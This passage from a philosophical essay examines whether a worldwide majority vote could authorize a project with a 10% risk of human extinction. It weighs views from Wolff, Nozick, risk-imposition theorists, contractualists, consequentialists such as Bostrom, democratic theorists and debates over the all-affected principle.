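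Under majority rule, the losing side must follow a law it rejected. The usual defences are that majority rule keeps the peace, promotes the general welfare, or puts most people on the winning side about as often as the losing one. Wolff says these may be good reasons to cooperate, but they do not give anyone a right to command, and people could have similar reasons to cooperate with a dictator. A promise to obey the majority would create an obligation. But Wolff calls this "voluntary slavery", because those who make the promise bind themselves to laws they may reject, just as they would by promising to obey a dictator chosen each day by lot.

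Wolff's worry does not depend on how many people vote. He proposed, more than half in earnest, that every home have a voting machine attached to its television, with a national vote each Friday after a week of debate. The referendum case is similar but larger, and it still leaves 3.2 billion people subject to a decision they voted against.

Wolff's argument is of limited use to the refuser. It denies authority to every law passed without unanimity, so it gives her no special complaint about a risk of extinction. It also concerns only the duty to obey commands. If Wolff is right, she has no duty to obey an order to leave the building site, but her main objection is that the project may kill her, whether or not anyone orders her to do anything. Even a society without a state would need some account of which dangers people may impose on one another.

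### Authority as more than a sum of private rights

Proceduralists such as Waldron and Christiano need not accept that a government's powers are a sum of private rights. No individual may tax her neighbours to pay for a school, yet most people think a fairly elected legislature may. A democrat can explain this by saying that people who live together need common rules, and that giving everyone an equal vote lets them make those rules without treating anyone as an inferior. On this view, the majority's power comes from citizens' relationship as equals, so individuals need not have transferred it from their own rights.

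On this view, the majority decides how far everyone's right to life extends, rather than waiving the refuser's right. This is much like a legislature setting a speed limit, which determines how much danger pedestrians must put up with. A defender of the democratic decision can therefore accept that only the holder may waive a right and still deny that the project needs a waiver.

Nozick also considers whether groups might acquire new rights through a principle of fairness, which he takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Under this principle, when people restrain themselves for a scheme that benefits everyone, those who have enjoyed the benefits owe the same restraint in return. Nozick responds with the example of a neighbourhood where 365 adults take turns providing entertainment over a public address system. He argues that someone who has enjoyed the entertainment for 138 days need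 not give up a day when his turn comes, since he may prefer to have neither the entertainment nor the duty. A refuser can likewise argue that she would enjoy the promised benefit but would rather go without it than run a 10% risk of death.

The philosopher John Harris's 1975 "survival lottery" is a harder test for the equality view. Whenever transplants could save two or more dying patients, a computer would pick a healthy person at random, and doctors would kill her for her organs. Suppose a country adopts the lottery by majority vote. Everyone had an equal vote, everyone runs the same risk of being picked, and everyone's chance of a long life goes up. If equality were enough, the lottery would bind those who voted against it. Few people would accept that, so proceduralists need a limit on what majorities may do to a person, and constitutional courts have set some.

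The lottery differs from the referendum project because the doctors need the chosen person to die, while the developers hope that nobody will. Steigleder's account of risk quotes Alan Gewirth's proposal that innocent people have an absolute right not to be the intended victims of a homicidal project. The lottery would violate this right but the referendum project would not, so a refuser needs a right that also covers unintended danger to object to the project.

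### A right against risk as well as harm

The project has a 90% chance of succeeding, and if it succeeds, it kills nobody. So the refuser also has to show that exposing her to the risk infringes a right even when no harm follows.

In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) considers a man who plays Russian roulette on someone who is asleep. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper is unharmed and never finds out. Even so, a bystander could have used force to stop the man, the law could punish him, and no amount of enjoyment would justify what he did. Smith takes these as signs that the man infringed the sleeper's right. The project would similarly expose everyone to a one-in-ten risk of death, though its supporters have a much better reason for imposing the risk than the man did.

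Stephen Perry thinks that imposing a risk can infringe a right even if the risk only reflects what people don't know. Steigleder discusses his example of a toxin that makes 25% of exposed workers ill. If only workers with a certain trait fall ill, the others were never in danger, even though nobody could tell them apart. In the same way, the project may already be certain to succeed for reasons nobody has discovered. Steigleder explains that imposing the risk can still infringe a right because people have to act on what they can reasonably assume beforehand. A man who picks up a pistol without checking it, points it at his companion and pulls the trigger acts wrongly even if the magazine turns out to be empty.

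*Risk imposition and freedom* (Ferretti 2016) argues that people at risk lose freedom, measured by the range of actions open to them without hindrance. They can lose it even if the risk never harms them, and the argument does not require showing that the risk lowers their welfare. Extinction would end all such freedom, but a successful project might give people more of it, for example by curing a disease that would have killed them at forty. If only the total matters, some people who refuse the risk may end up with more freedom. To object to the project, they would have to add that nobody may gamble with their freedom to increase it without asking them.

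In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) connect the wrong of imposing risks with domination. Even a slave with a kind master is dominated, because the master could interfere at any time. A vote would take the decision away from a few executives, but people who refuse the risk might still be dominated, since they share control of the decision but the majority can overrule them. Even if nobody dominated them, they would still face a 10% chance of death, so domination cannot be their whole complaint.

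### Why such a right seems to forbid driving

The worry that a veto would block ordinary activities also applies to a right against risk. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem, which Holm (2016) examines in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*. Such a right would seem to forbid driving, and even making toast, since a toaster might start a fire that kills a neighbour. Nozick saw that his own theory faced this problem. Natural-rights theorists hold that stealing even a pin violates a right, so they cannot easily claim that a tiny chance of killing someone is too small to count.

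The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson critically examined the idea that people have a right against any risk of harm. One alternative is to limit the right to risks above some threshold. Smith illustrates a difficulty with this using the example of a man who picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires at a neighbour for fun. The risk may be smaller than that of many everyday activities, but it is still wrong for him to fire.

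A threshold can also favour spreading a danger among more people. In an example from David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, where it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his only neighbour, or in a river, where it has a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people. A threshold between those two figures would protect the neighbour but nobody along the river, even though the chance that someone there comes to harm is over 60%. Extinction is different because everyone dies or nobody does, so each refuser's 10% risk is also the chance that anyone dies, and it does not shrink when 8 billion people share the danger.

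Smith's own solution is to ask how much special explanation the harm would need. If a toaster killed a neighbour, people would look for a cause such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. A death in a game of Russian roulette would need no such explanation, however many revolvers the player had to choose from. By this test, the source of the project's 10% risk of extinction matters. If the developers released something that nobody knew how to control, extinction would be one of the normal outcomes. It would need more explanation if it could happen only after several safeguards had failed. Smith allows that a high probability of harm might also infringe a right, in which case the 10% would be enough whatever its source.

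Steigleder also tries to avoid paralysis without relying on probability alone. He thinks drivers may impose a risk on pedestrians because careful driving keeps it under control and a general ban would restrict drivers' freedom too much. He does not extend this permission to risks that could kill a great many people, even if they appear controllable, unless there is a sufficient reason to impose them. He gives three kinds of reason. The first is explicit agreement from everyone affected, which the refusers have not given. The second is an emergency in which more important rights take priority, and he thinks a very good chance of saving many people might then justify a smaller risk to others. The third is that the risk is an unavoidable part of a practice that protects everyone from greater risks.

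The referendum project would be hard to justify on any of these grounds. Its supporters could point to the diseases it would cure, but Steigleder requires such a practice to leave each person's rights better protected, and a healthy twenty-year-old who faces a 10% chance of death now may well be worse protected than before. Steigleder also urges special precaution about catastrophic risks. His account does not prevent a democratic government from imposing some serious dangers, and he accepts compulsory military service in a country's defence, for example. But the government must justify such dangers on one of the grounds above, which do not include a majority vote.

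### Compensation when nobody survives

The other standard reply to paralysis is that people may impose some risks if they compensate those affected. A driver who damages a fence can pay for it, so the owner does not need to forbid driving near the fence. Nozick considers two versions, in which the person who imposes the risk pays either only those who come to harm or everyone he exposes.

Compensation after the harm is already a problem when the victim dies, because they are not there to receive it. Nozick suggests that the money could go to the victim's estate. People could also benefit while alive by selling the right to this payment to a company, for at most the payment multiplied by the probability that it will fall due. If there is a 10% chance that someone's estate will be owed $1 million, they could sell that right for at most $100,000.

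Extinction would make the claim worthless, because nobody would be left to pay it and no heir or company would be left to collect. A buyer would therefore offer nothing for it today, however large the promised sum. The same applies to any insurance that pays out only if the project fails.

The refusers could at least be paid before the project begins. If each of the 3.2 billion refusers received $100,000 for being exposed, the total would be $320 trillion, or roughly three times what the world produces in a year. Supporters might reply that the refusers will share in the project's benefits, which could be worth more than the money. That gives the refusers a reason to reconsider, but others would still be setting the price for them. Nozick objects to even generous compensation of this kind, because a system that lets people cross others' boundaries for a fee uses those others as means. His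 reasons for allowing exceptions apply mainly when asking first is impossible or very costly, whereas in the referendum case the refusers have already been asked and have said no.

Holm finds serious practical problems with both replies. He concludes that without an adequate account of the threshold, the paralysis problem seems fatal to a right against risk. This conclusion matters less in the referendum case, where the risk is well above any plausible threshold, than it does for advanced AI, where people cannot agree on how large the risk is.

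### Infringing a right and violating it

McCarthy avoids the threshold by accepting that every imposed risk, however small, infringes a right. This does not forbid driving, because he thinks that infringing a right, or acting against it, is permissible when the reasons for doing so sufficiently outweigh the burden on the person who holds it. An infringement violates the right only if it lacks sufficient justification. For example, a man who suddenly falls ill and takes a drug he needs from someone else's large supply, with no time to ask, infringes the owner's right but does not violate it.

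Smith replies that this makes rights too weak. If making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, then wanting toast must be enough to justify the infringement, and a right that is so easy to override seems hardly worth having. This objection has less force here, because the project's supporters can cite much larger benefits.

The distinction weakens the transfer argument, because a majority that cannot waive the refusers' rights might still be justified in infringing them. The drug example gives this limited support, since the man had no time to ask the owner, who lost something replaceable, whereas the refusers have said no and stand to lose their lives. But the reasons for an infringement can also be much stronger than they were in that case. Even Nozick, who treats rights as close to absolute, leaves open whether people may infringe them to avert what he calls "catastrophic moral horror".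 The risky attempt to deflect an asteroid would have a much better claim to that exception than the referendum project. In either case, the justification would come from the danger averted, and would be just as strong if the vote had gone the other way.

Even if the infringement is justified, the refusers still have their rights, so the majority owes them something. If the man who took the drug recovers, he should replace it and explain himself to the owner. The majority likewise owes the refusers its reasons, and it should not act as though the vote had turned their objection into agreement. If the project succeeds, they should have a full share of the benefit even though they voted against it. If it failed, it would be too late to make amends, so the majority's most important duty is to make the risk as small as possible beforehand. If ten more years of work would cut the chance of extinction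 from 10% to 1%, supporters who went ahead now would have to justify the extra 9 percentage points to the refusers, and they could cite only what would be lost by waiting.

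## Views on which a vote is neither necessary nor sufficient

Contractualists hold that a risk is permissible if and only if it can be justified to each person exposed to it. Consequentialists ask instead whether going ahead would have better results than stopping. On either view, a project could be permissible even if most people voted against it, or impermissible even if most voted for it.

### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

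T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known version of contractualism. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, sets out Scanlon's test, on which an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, for example because of what it would do to their lives, so nobody can add many small complaints together to outweigh one large one. Nor can people reasonably reject a principle because it burdens them if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. On this test, killing one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort is wrong because none of the ten million has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

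Like hypothetical consent, the contractualist test concerns what people have reason to accept, whether or not they have accepted it. Contractualists consider the reasons that anyone in a given position would normally have. Someone who votes no only because she dislikes the developers has not shown that the project is wrong. Healthy twenty-year-olds have a serious reason to object even if most of them voted yes without much thought.

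### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

Scanlon's test is harder to apply when a burden may never occur. Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless a government chooses one of two vaccines. With the safe vaccine, every child survives but has one leg paralysed. The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die, though nobody knows which.

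Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues that contractualists should judge such risks ex ante, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates the argument by scoring full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The safe vaccine gives a child called Ann a score of 8, while the risky one gives her an expected score of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky vaccine, and the same is true for every other child. Whatever happens, the government can tell each family that it did what was best for their child on the information it had.

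The ex post view is that we should judge a choice by what happens to people afterwards. Some child will almost certainly die if the government chooses the risky vaccine, and death is a much greater burden than a paralysed leg, so the government should choose the safe one. Scanlon originally held this view but later changed his mind, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

Rüger defends the ex post view with a story about a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. A bystander must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive but be disfigured. If the bystander can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will say he should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box.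 If a disfigured life scores 9.5 out of 10, each then has slightly better prospects if the villain shoots at that box (about 9.62 against 9.52), so Frick's view favours killing whoever is inside. Rüger finds it incredible that opaque glass could change what the bystander should do, and thinks Frick's view has let small benefits to 25 people outweigh one person's life.

The hostage case has less force against a risk of extinction. The hostage in the ordinary box dies so that 25 others can escape disfigurement, whereas if the project fails, nobody benefits from the deaths.

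The usual ex post argument is also weaker here, because it assumes that somebody will almost certainly suffer, whereas the project will probably kill nobody. Endörfer allows that ex post contractualists might discount a harm when it is not almost certain that anyone will suffer it, but Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, describes ex post contractualism as giving a burden its full weight however improbable it is. On that description, a refuser could object to the project as though it were certain to kill her. But she could object just as strongly to a one-in-a-billion risk, and a dying patient who needed the project's cure could object just as strongly to stopping the project.

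### Two people facing the same lottery

Frick's argument is easy to apply to the vaccine because every child has the same prospects, but a risk of extinction falls on people whose prospects differ. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone at once and otherwise adds five years to each life. If it went ahead, an old man who can expect 3 more years would have 0.9 × (3 + 5) = 7.2 expected years, and a young woman who can expect 60 would have 0.9 × (60 + 5) = 58.5. He gains 4.2 years and she loses 1.5. The break-even point is 45 remaining years, so anyone who can expect more than that does better if the project stops.

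If 60% of voters were in the old man's position, the project would win the referendum. But the young woman's complaint would be just as strong as if she had been outvoted by one person, because contractualists compare individuals' complaints one at a time.

But her complaint may not be the strongest. The old man's expected gain in years from the project is larger than her expected loss, so if only expected years matter, Frick's view favours the project. It would do so even if he were the only person in his position and everyone else had voted no. She could reply that the project would take something from her, while stopping it would only deny him a gain. Contractualists who find this convincing might permit a risky project only if it leaves nobody worse off in expectation. Under that rule she could block the project unless the developers reduced the risk of extinction below about 7.7%, because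 she would then expect to gain too.

Some philosophers doubt that contractualism offers a real alternative to adding up costs and benefits. James (2012) argues in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* that allowing ex post objections makes most public policy hard to justify, but that a fully ex ante contractualism may lead to the same recommendations as cost-benefit analysis. Fried (2015) concludes in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles amount to aggregation, and that the rest would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risky conduct.

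The ex ante version does sometimes differ from a cost-benefit sum. Suppose 90% of people can expect 40 more years and 10% can expect 60. The project gives each person in the larger group an extra half a year and takes a year and a half from each person in the smaller group. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.3 years, so the project would pass a cost-benefit analysis that counted only these years, and 90% of people would vote for it if everyone followed their own interests. It would be ruled out on Frick's view, because the largest individual loss from going ahead is three times the largest individual loss from stopping. Fried's other worry is harder to answer, especially for anyone who requires that nobody be left worse off, because almost every new road or factory slightly worsens somebody's prospects.

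For contractualists, a vote is at most evidence of how a project affects people in different positions. A refuser might add that having no say is itself a burden, which could give her grounds to reject any principle that lets a few executives decide. Giving her a vote would remove that complaint but not her complaint about the 1.5 years.

### Consent as a means to good results

Consequentialists hold that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. Consent still matters to most of them, because people usually know what is good for them and suffer when others override their wishes. But if continuing a project would do more good than stopping it, a consequentialist has no further reason to honour a refusal, whether it comes from one person or from 3.2 billion.

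In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), the blogger Decker defends accepting a substantial risk of extinction from AI, partly on such grounds. He argues that everyone now alive will die anyway, and that only artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most tasks, could plausibly prevent this. Extinction, he writes, would just be "the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". If the only choices were to stop AI entirely or develop it at considerable risk, he would develop it. He acknowledges that utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, could disagree, because their answer depends on how likely extinction is and how good life would be with and without AGI.

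Decker also thinks that death doesn't harm the dead, since they experience nothing. This weakens his case, because it would make deaths from old age equally harmless. He could still value the extra years that AGI might bring, but extinction would take years away too. He adds that people who object to imposing risks also drive to work, and that arguing about how much risk is acceptable concedes the point to consequentialism. The second claim seems hasty, since contractualists care about the size of a risk without adding up different people's gains and losses.

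Decker appeals to hypothetical consent as well as to results. He believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. He offers no survey to support this, and in the referendum case 3.2 billion people have turned down a similar offer.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long known for warning about existential risk, makes a more detailed calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people already alive and leaves future generations for later work. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it would then increase life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If it raised the average remaining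 life only to 60 years, the limit would be about 33%.

With a benefit that large, the old man and the young woman no longer disagree. At a 10% risk of extinction, her expected years would rise from 60 to 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260. Frick's test would probably permit the project too, and someone who refused would have to explain why expected years are the wrong measure of her interests. One reason, which Bostrom himself gives, is that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, even with a small bonus for taking the bet. In his later models, which allow for this reluctance, accepting a high risk is still often the better choice.

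Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery, but a patient is entitled to refuse. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent and says that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000, since many care about future generations as well as their own lifespan. A consequentialist could accept this second criticism without accepting the first. If expected years of life leave out much of what people value, asking people is a good way to learn what the outcomes would be worth, but their answers would not be binding.

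Votes are a crude way of finding out, because they count people without measuring how much each stands to gain or lose. Suppose 60% of people, rather than 90%, can expect 40 more years and the rest can expect 60. The project still wins if people vote in their own interest, but people now lose an average of 0.3 expected years. Surveys or long discussions might show the strength of people's preferences better than a yes-or-no ballot.

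Requiring a vote can also protect people from developers who persuade themselves that a risk is worth taking because they expect wealth or glory from success. Consequentialists might therefore support a firm rule that nobody may impose an existential risk without a vote, even though the rule would sometimes block a good project. But if they were certain of the results and trusted the people in charge, they would have no reason to require a vote.

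### Whether democracies are good at avoiding catastrophe

The consequentialist case for requiring a vote depends on whether democracies make better decisions about existential risk. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024) holds that they do. Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which counts a failure to reach very advanced technology as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. Most people probably do not share that view, and Cremer and Kemp consider it dangerous to let a small group with unusual values judge which risks are worth taking. In the original 2021 version, they also warned that expected-value calculations can make contested moral assumptions and guesses about probability look scientific.

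Cremer and Kemp think the future of humanity is a communal project, so anyone who wants to exclude people from decisions about it needs compelling reasons. They also expect democracies to make fewer mistakes. For this they rely on Hong and Page, who found that a diverse group can solve problems more accurately than a less diverse one even if its members are individually less accurate, and on Hélène Landemore, who used this result to argue for inclusive democracy. Cremer and Kemp define democracy as including deliberation as well as voting.

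Finally, Cremer and Kemp argue that democracy acts as a fail-safe, because voters are unlikely to tolerate a catastrophe that could kill them. They point out that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, that surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons, and that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended wide-ranging action. Emergency powers, by contrast, can make disasters worse. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where executives used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers controlled for each disaster's severity.

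This evidence comes mostly from dangers that offer voters little in return. A famine doesn't extend anyone's life, but the old man in the example gains from accepting a 10% risk of extinction and might sensibly vote for it. Voters' self-interest is a less reliable fail-safe when a project that threatens their lives could also extend them.

The philosophers J. Joseph Porter and Adam Gibbons are more doubtful about democracy. Their paper *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* starts from John Rawls's original position, in which imaginary representatives choose principles of justice for a society. The representatives know general facts about politics and psychology, but not which generation they belong to or what place they will have in it. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political liberty, including one vote per person.

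Porter and Gibbons argue that the representatives have reason to drop this requirement. The representatives must choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed, and no generation would want its predecessors to have left it facing a high risk of extinction. They would also know that in democracies most voters are poorly informed, many reason badly about politics, and politicians who want to be re-elected favour quick benefits. So it is doubtful that democracy always minimizes existential risk, and nobody knows which system would. Porter and Gibbons therefore propose "political experimentalism", which would let societies try some non-democratic systems that still protect other basic liberties. One such system might give better-informed citizens more political power, and another might choose legislators by lot.

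Porter and Gibbons consider the objection that crowds can be wiser than their members. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem. If 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 49% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. They doubt that most voters do better than chance on many important questions, and they note that measures against existential risk are rarely on the ballot. They make a similar reply to the research that Cremer and Kemp rely on, since diverse groups outperform experts only if their members are competent enough.

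Another objection is that existing democracies do better than existing autocracies. Porter and Gibbons don't dispute this, but they say liberal institutions may explain much of the difference, and that the comparison leaves out untried liberal systems. They also don't think reform would be enough. An ombudsman for future generations or a quota for young legislators might make a democracy more concerned about the distant future without making its voters better informed. Giving young people's votes extra weight would also violate the equality that the reform was supposed to preserve.

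Rawls's defenders might also reply that unequal political power would insult the people who had less of it. Porter and Gibbons answer that judicial review gives judges powers that other citizens lack without implying that those citizens are moral inferiors. They also believe that Rawls's main argument for political equality, from self-respect, fails, and that it would not outweigh the danger of extinction even if it succeeded. But they do not argue for this, so they claim only that the representatives have a significant reason to drop the requirement, though other reasons might outweigh it.

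Their conclusion is modest, because almost no system would always minimize existential risk. They also recognize that a society cannot wait for an extinction to learn which system handles the risk best, so it would have to judge its experiments by how well they dealt with other long-term problems. A government that did not answer to voters might be hard to remove if the experiment went badly.

Porter and Gibbons worry about ignorance, but some of it is absent from the referendum case, where everyone knows the odds. Even if they are right about real elections, their argument would not entitle a company or an unelected government to run a 10% risk of extinction. They want institutions that reduce such risks, and a non-democratic body that did this well might have stopped the project before it came to a vote. Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the public is cautious is a good reason to let voters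 block a dangerous project, but a much weaker reason to treat their approval as proof that the risk is worth taking.

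## Who must have a say: the all-affected principle

In the referendum case, all 8 billion people at risk can vote. Suppose instead that only the country building the project had voted, with the same 60% in favour. Someone abroad who refuses the risk could then object that nobody asked her, a simpler complaint than having voted and lost. Many democratic theorists would agree with her, because they think a vote can authorize a risk only if everyone exposed to it can take part.

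A maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code holds that what touches all must have the approval of all. The modern version, the all-affected principle, holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates this with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate, others get worse storms, and one country sends soldiers to stop him. Even if every American had supported him, the people in the countries with worse storms would have had no say.

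### A people cannot vote on who the people are

In 1983 the political theorist Frederick Whelan explained why a vote cannot settle who belongs to the electorate. Somebody must first decide who may vote on that question, and that decision raises the same difficulty. This is the boundary problem. Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot resolve disputes about boundaries by itself, and that its supporters should claim less for it.

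*The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) gives the example of Northern Ireland. A unionist may accept a referendum held across the United Kingdom, while an Irish nationalist rejects it because he thinks the border that defines the electorate is illegitimate. Both may be committed democrats, but a vote will not settle their disagreement until they agree on who should be allowed to vote.

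But Arrhenius denies that the regress defeats the all-affected principle. Whom a decision affects depends on people's interests and on what the decision would do to them, which can be investigated without an earlier vote. Similarly, he notes, utilitarians never suggest settling what well-being is by applying the utilitarian principle. He also points out that the regress would end if everybody were included.

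His reply works better as a statement of the ideal than as a way of running an election, because somebody still has to draw up the electoral roll and people may dispute it. For a risk of extinction, there is little to dispute once everyone accepts that the risk is real. But if the developers insisted that their project could not kill anyone, they could also deny that people abroad had a claim to a vote. The disagreement about who belongs to the demos, the people entitled to take part, would then be a disagreement about the risk.

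### From the affected to the possibly affected

Robert Dahl gave the principle its best-known modern formulation in 1970, when he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. He thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. He also saw that it might require separate electorates for school policy and zoning, since these affect different residents of the same city, and that people who pay more tax might deserve more influence. A Latin American friend had told Dahl, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

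Robert Goodin argued for a broader version of the principle in a 2007 article, and Lagerspetz (2015) sets out that argument in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* before criticizing its implications. Suppose a council can afford either a clinic in one village or a road in another. If the principle covers only people whose situation the decision actually changes, then only the first village was entitled to vote if the council builds the clinic, and only the second if it builds the road. Nobody could know who should have voted until after the vote. The obvious remedy is to include everyone whom any option might affect.

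But the council could also have spent the money in a third village, or sent it abroad. Once those possibilities count too, it is hard to exclude anyone. Goodin accepted the conclusion that, ideally, almost every person alive would have a vote on almost every decision made anywhere. He admitted that this was impractical and suggested looking for arrangements that come as close to it as possible.

### Why extinction is an easier case

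One can conclude that everyone should vote on a risk of extinction without going as far as Goodin. Arrhenius thinks that the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, is no business of Icelanders, but that the teachers' hair spray is their business if it destroys the ozone layer. By the same reasoning, a project that could kill Icelanders is clearly their business too.

Supporters of the principle disagree about which interests count. In *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, Warren (2017) limits it to people's fundamental interests in developing and governing their own lives. That excludes many trivial effects but includes death. The political theorist David Held proposed asking how many people a problem affects, how severely it affects them, and whether decisions at a lower level could deal with it. Extinction would affect everyone as severely as possible, and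 no town or country could protect its residents through its own laws alone.

Some versions of the all-affected principle count only likely effects, and death is not a likely effect when its probability is 10%. These versions would still give everyone a say in the referendum case, because the project also has a 90% chance of greatly benefiting everyone, so it will almost certainly change everyone's life. But if the developers kept the benefit to themselves, these versions might exclude people who faced only the 10% risk. That seems a good reason to reject them, since a person with a one-in-ten chance of being killed has an obvious interest in the decision.

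A risk of extinction also avoids the opposite problem, letting unaffected people vote, because it affects everyone. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that matters to 1,000 people but on which a million others may vote. Goodin thought this would do no harm, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz replies that real people also vote from prejudice or a wish to interfere, so the million could easily overrule the thousand.

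### Affected, but with no right to vote

Nozick thought that being affected was not enough to give anyone a vote. In his example, four men propose to the same woman. Her choice will matter greatly to all of them, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries.

Warren answers that the principle exists to protect people's control over their own lives, so it cannot give the suitors control over the woman's. This seems right about marriage, but it makes the principle depend on an earlier view about which decisions belong to one person. The developers might claim to be in the woman's position, since they are choosing what to do with their own laboratory. But a rejected suitor keeps the life he had before he proposed, whereas people the project kills do not. The refuser has a better claim to that position, because others are voting on her life. The example therefore supports the refuser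 against the developers, but it also raises the question of why other voters should decide for her.

Some critics would base a right to vote on something other than being affected. Fung and Gray describe the case of Laura Valentini, who as a non-citizen could not vote in the Brexit referendum, although the result affected her greatly. She thinks she was entitled to some influence because she contributed to the cooperative arrangements that sustain the United Kingdom. This is a plausible account of her own case, but it would give little claim to a say to a subsistence farmer who had contributed nothing to the project and would die with everyone else if it failed.

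Lagerspetz mainly objects that Goodin's version is useless for drawing boundaries. If the ideal has no boundaries and is out of reach, people have to draw boundaries on some other basis. The principle also does not imply that the next-largest group should decide. Suppose that 5 billion people could vote on the project but the governments of the other 3 billion refused to hold the ballot. The result would not necessarily be five-eighths legitimate, because if the 5 billion lived in richer countries and expected to benefit first, they might approve a risk that the rest would have rejected. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, suggests that when some affected people cannot take part, it may even be better to include none than to favour those who can.

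Even if Lagerspetz is right, the principle can still show that a partial electorate lacks the authority it claims, though it may not identify which partial electorate is best. Fung and Gray call this modest use a tripwire, which alerts people to a possible democratic deficit when a decision harms someone who had no influence over it.

Lagerspetz would keep a weaker principle, under which a person significantly affected by a decision has a right to be heard. She might be entitled to receive information, object, appeal or sue, without having an equal vote. That is enough for many decisions, but it looks inadequate for someone who may die, because a surgeon who listened carefully to a patient's refusal and then operated anyway would have respected her right to be heard.

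### Whether exposure to a lethal risk counts as subjection

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, under which everyone bound or coerced by a decision should have a say in it. This explains why residents vote on their country's laws and foreigners usually do not, even when those laws affect them. Lagerspetz traces how the principle influenced the extension of the vote, and quotes the French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges, who argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature.

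On a narrow reading, nobody is subject to the project, because it issues no orders that the people at risk could obey or disobey. Arrhenius objects to this kind of reading with the example of nuclear plants on Sweden's south coast, across the water from Copenhagen. Swedish rules on maintaining the reactors don't legally bind Danes, but he thinks Danes are justified in wanting a say. He adds that he has to obey South Africa's laws during the week he spends there each year, but that this doesn't entitle him to vote in its elections.

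A supporter of the all-subjected principle could reply that a lethal risk is itself a kind of subjection. Laws need justifying to the people under them partly because those people cannot opt out, and someone exposed to a risk of extinction cannot opt out either. In one respect, a person who refuses the risk is worse off than the women de Gouges had in mind. They could at least hope to avoid the scaffold by obeying the law, but obedience would not protect her if the project failed.

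But stretching "subjection" to cover every danger that people cannot avoid would make it hard to tell the two principles apart. An asteroid is also unavoidable, but it subjects nobody, so the wider sense would have to require that other people deliberately imposed the danger. The Danes could say that about the reactors. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude in *Enfranchising all subjected* that even the best account of the all-subjected principle has serious difficulties, and that the best remedy may be to treat it as a subset of the all-affected principle.

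Another, narrower argument keeps the usual meaning of "subjection". Supporters of democratic authorization say that the result would bind those who object, for example by giving them a duty not to block the site. If they mean objectors everywhere, they are claiming authority over everyone, and the all-subjected principle then requires that everyone have a vote. They could avoid this by claiming authority only over their own citizens, but then they could not say that the result binds objectors abroad.

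### Weighting votes by what people have at stake

If people should have a vote because a decision affects them, perhaps people it affects more should have more votes. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey defended this proposal in 2010. They argued that equal votes show equal respect when people's stakes are roughly equal, but that when stakes differ greatly, equal power leaves some people at the mercy of others who hardly care about the result.

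*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) supports weighting votes by stakes with an example. Three people vote on three proposals, each of which matters enormously to a different person and very little to the other two. With equal votes, each person loses 2–1 on the only proposal she really cares about. If votes are weighted by stakes, each person wins on that proposal, and all three have more control over their own lives.

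Angell and Huseby accept that equal votes are right when a decision affects everyone equally. But a decision to risk extinction can affect people unequally, even though extinction would kill everyone, so votes may still need to be weighted. In the earlier case of the old man and the young woman, each faced a 10% chance of extinction and would otherwise gain five years of life. He expected to gain 4.2 years and she expected to lose 1.5.

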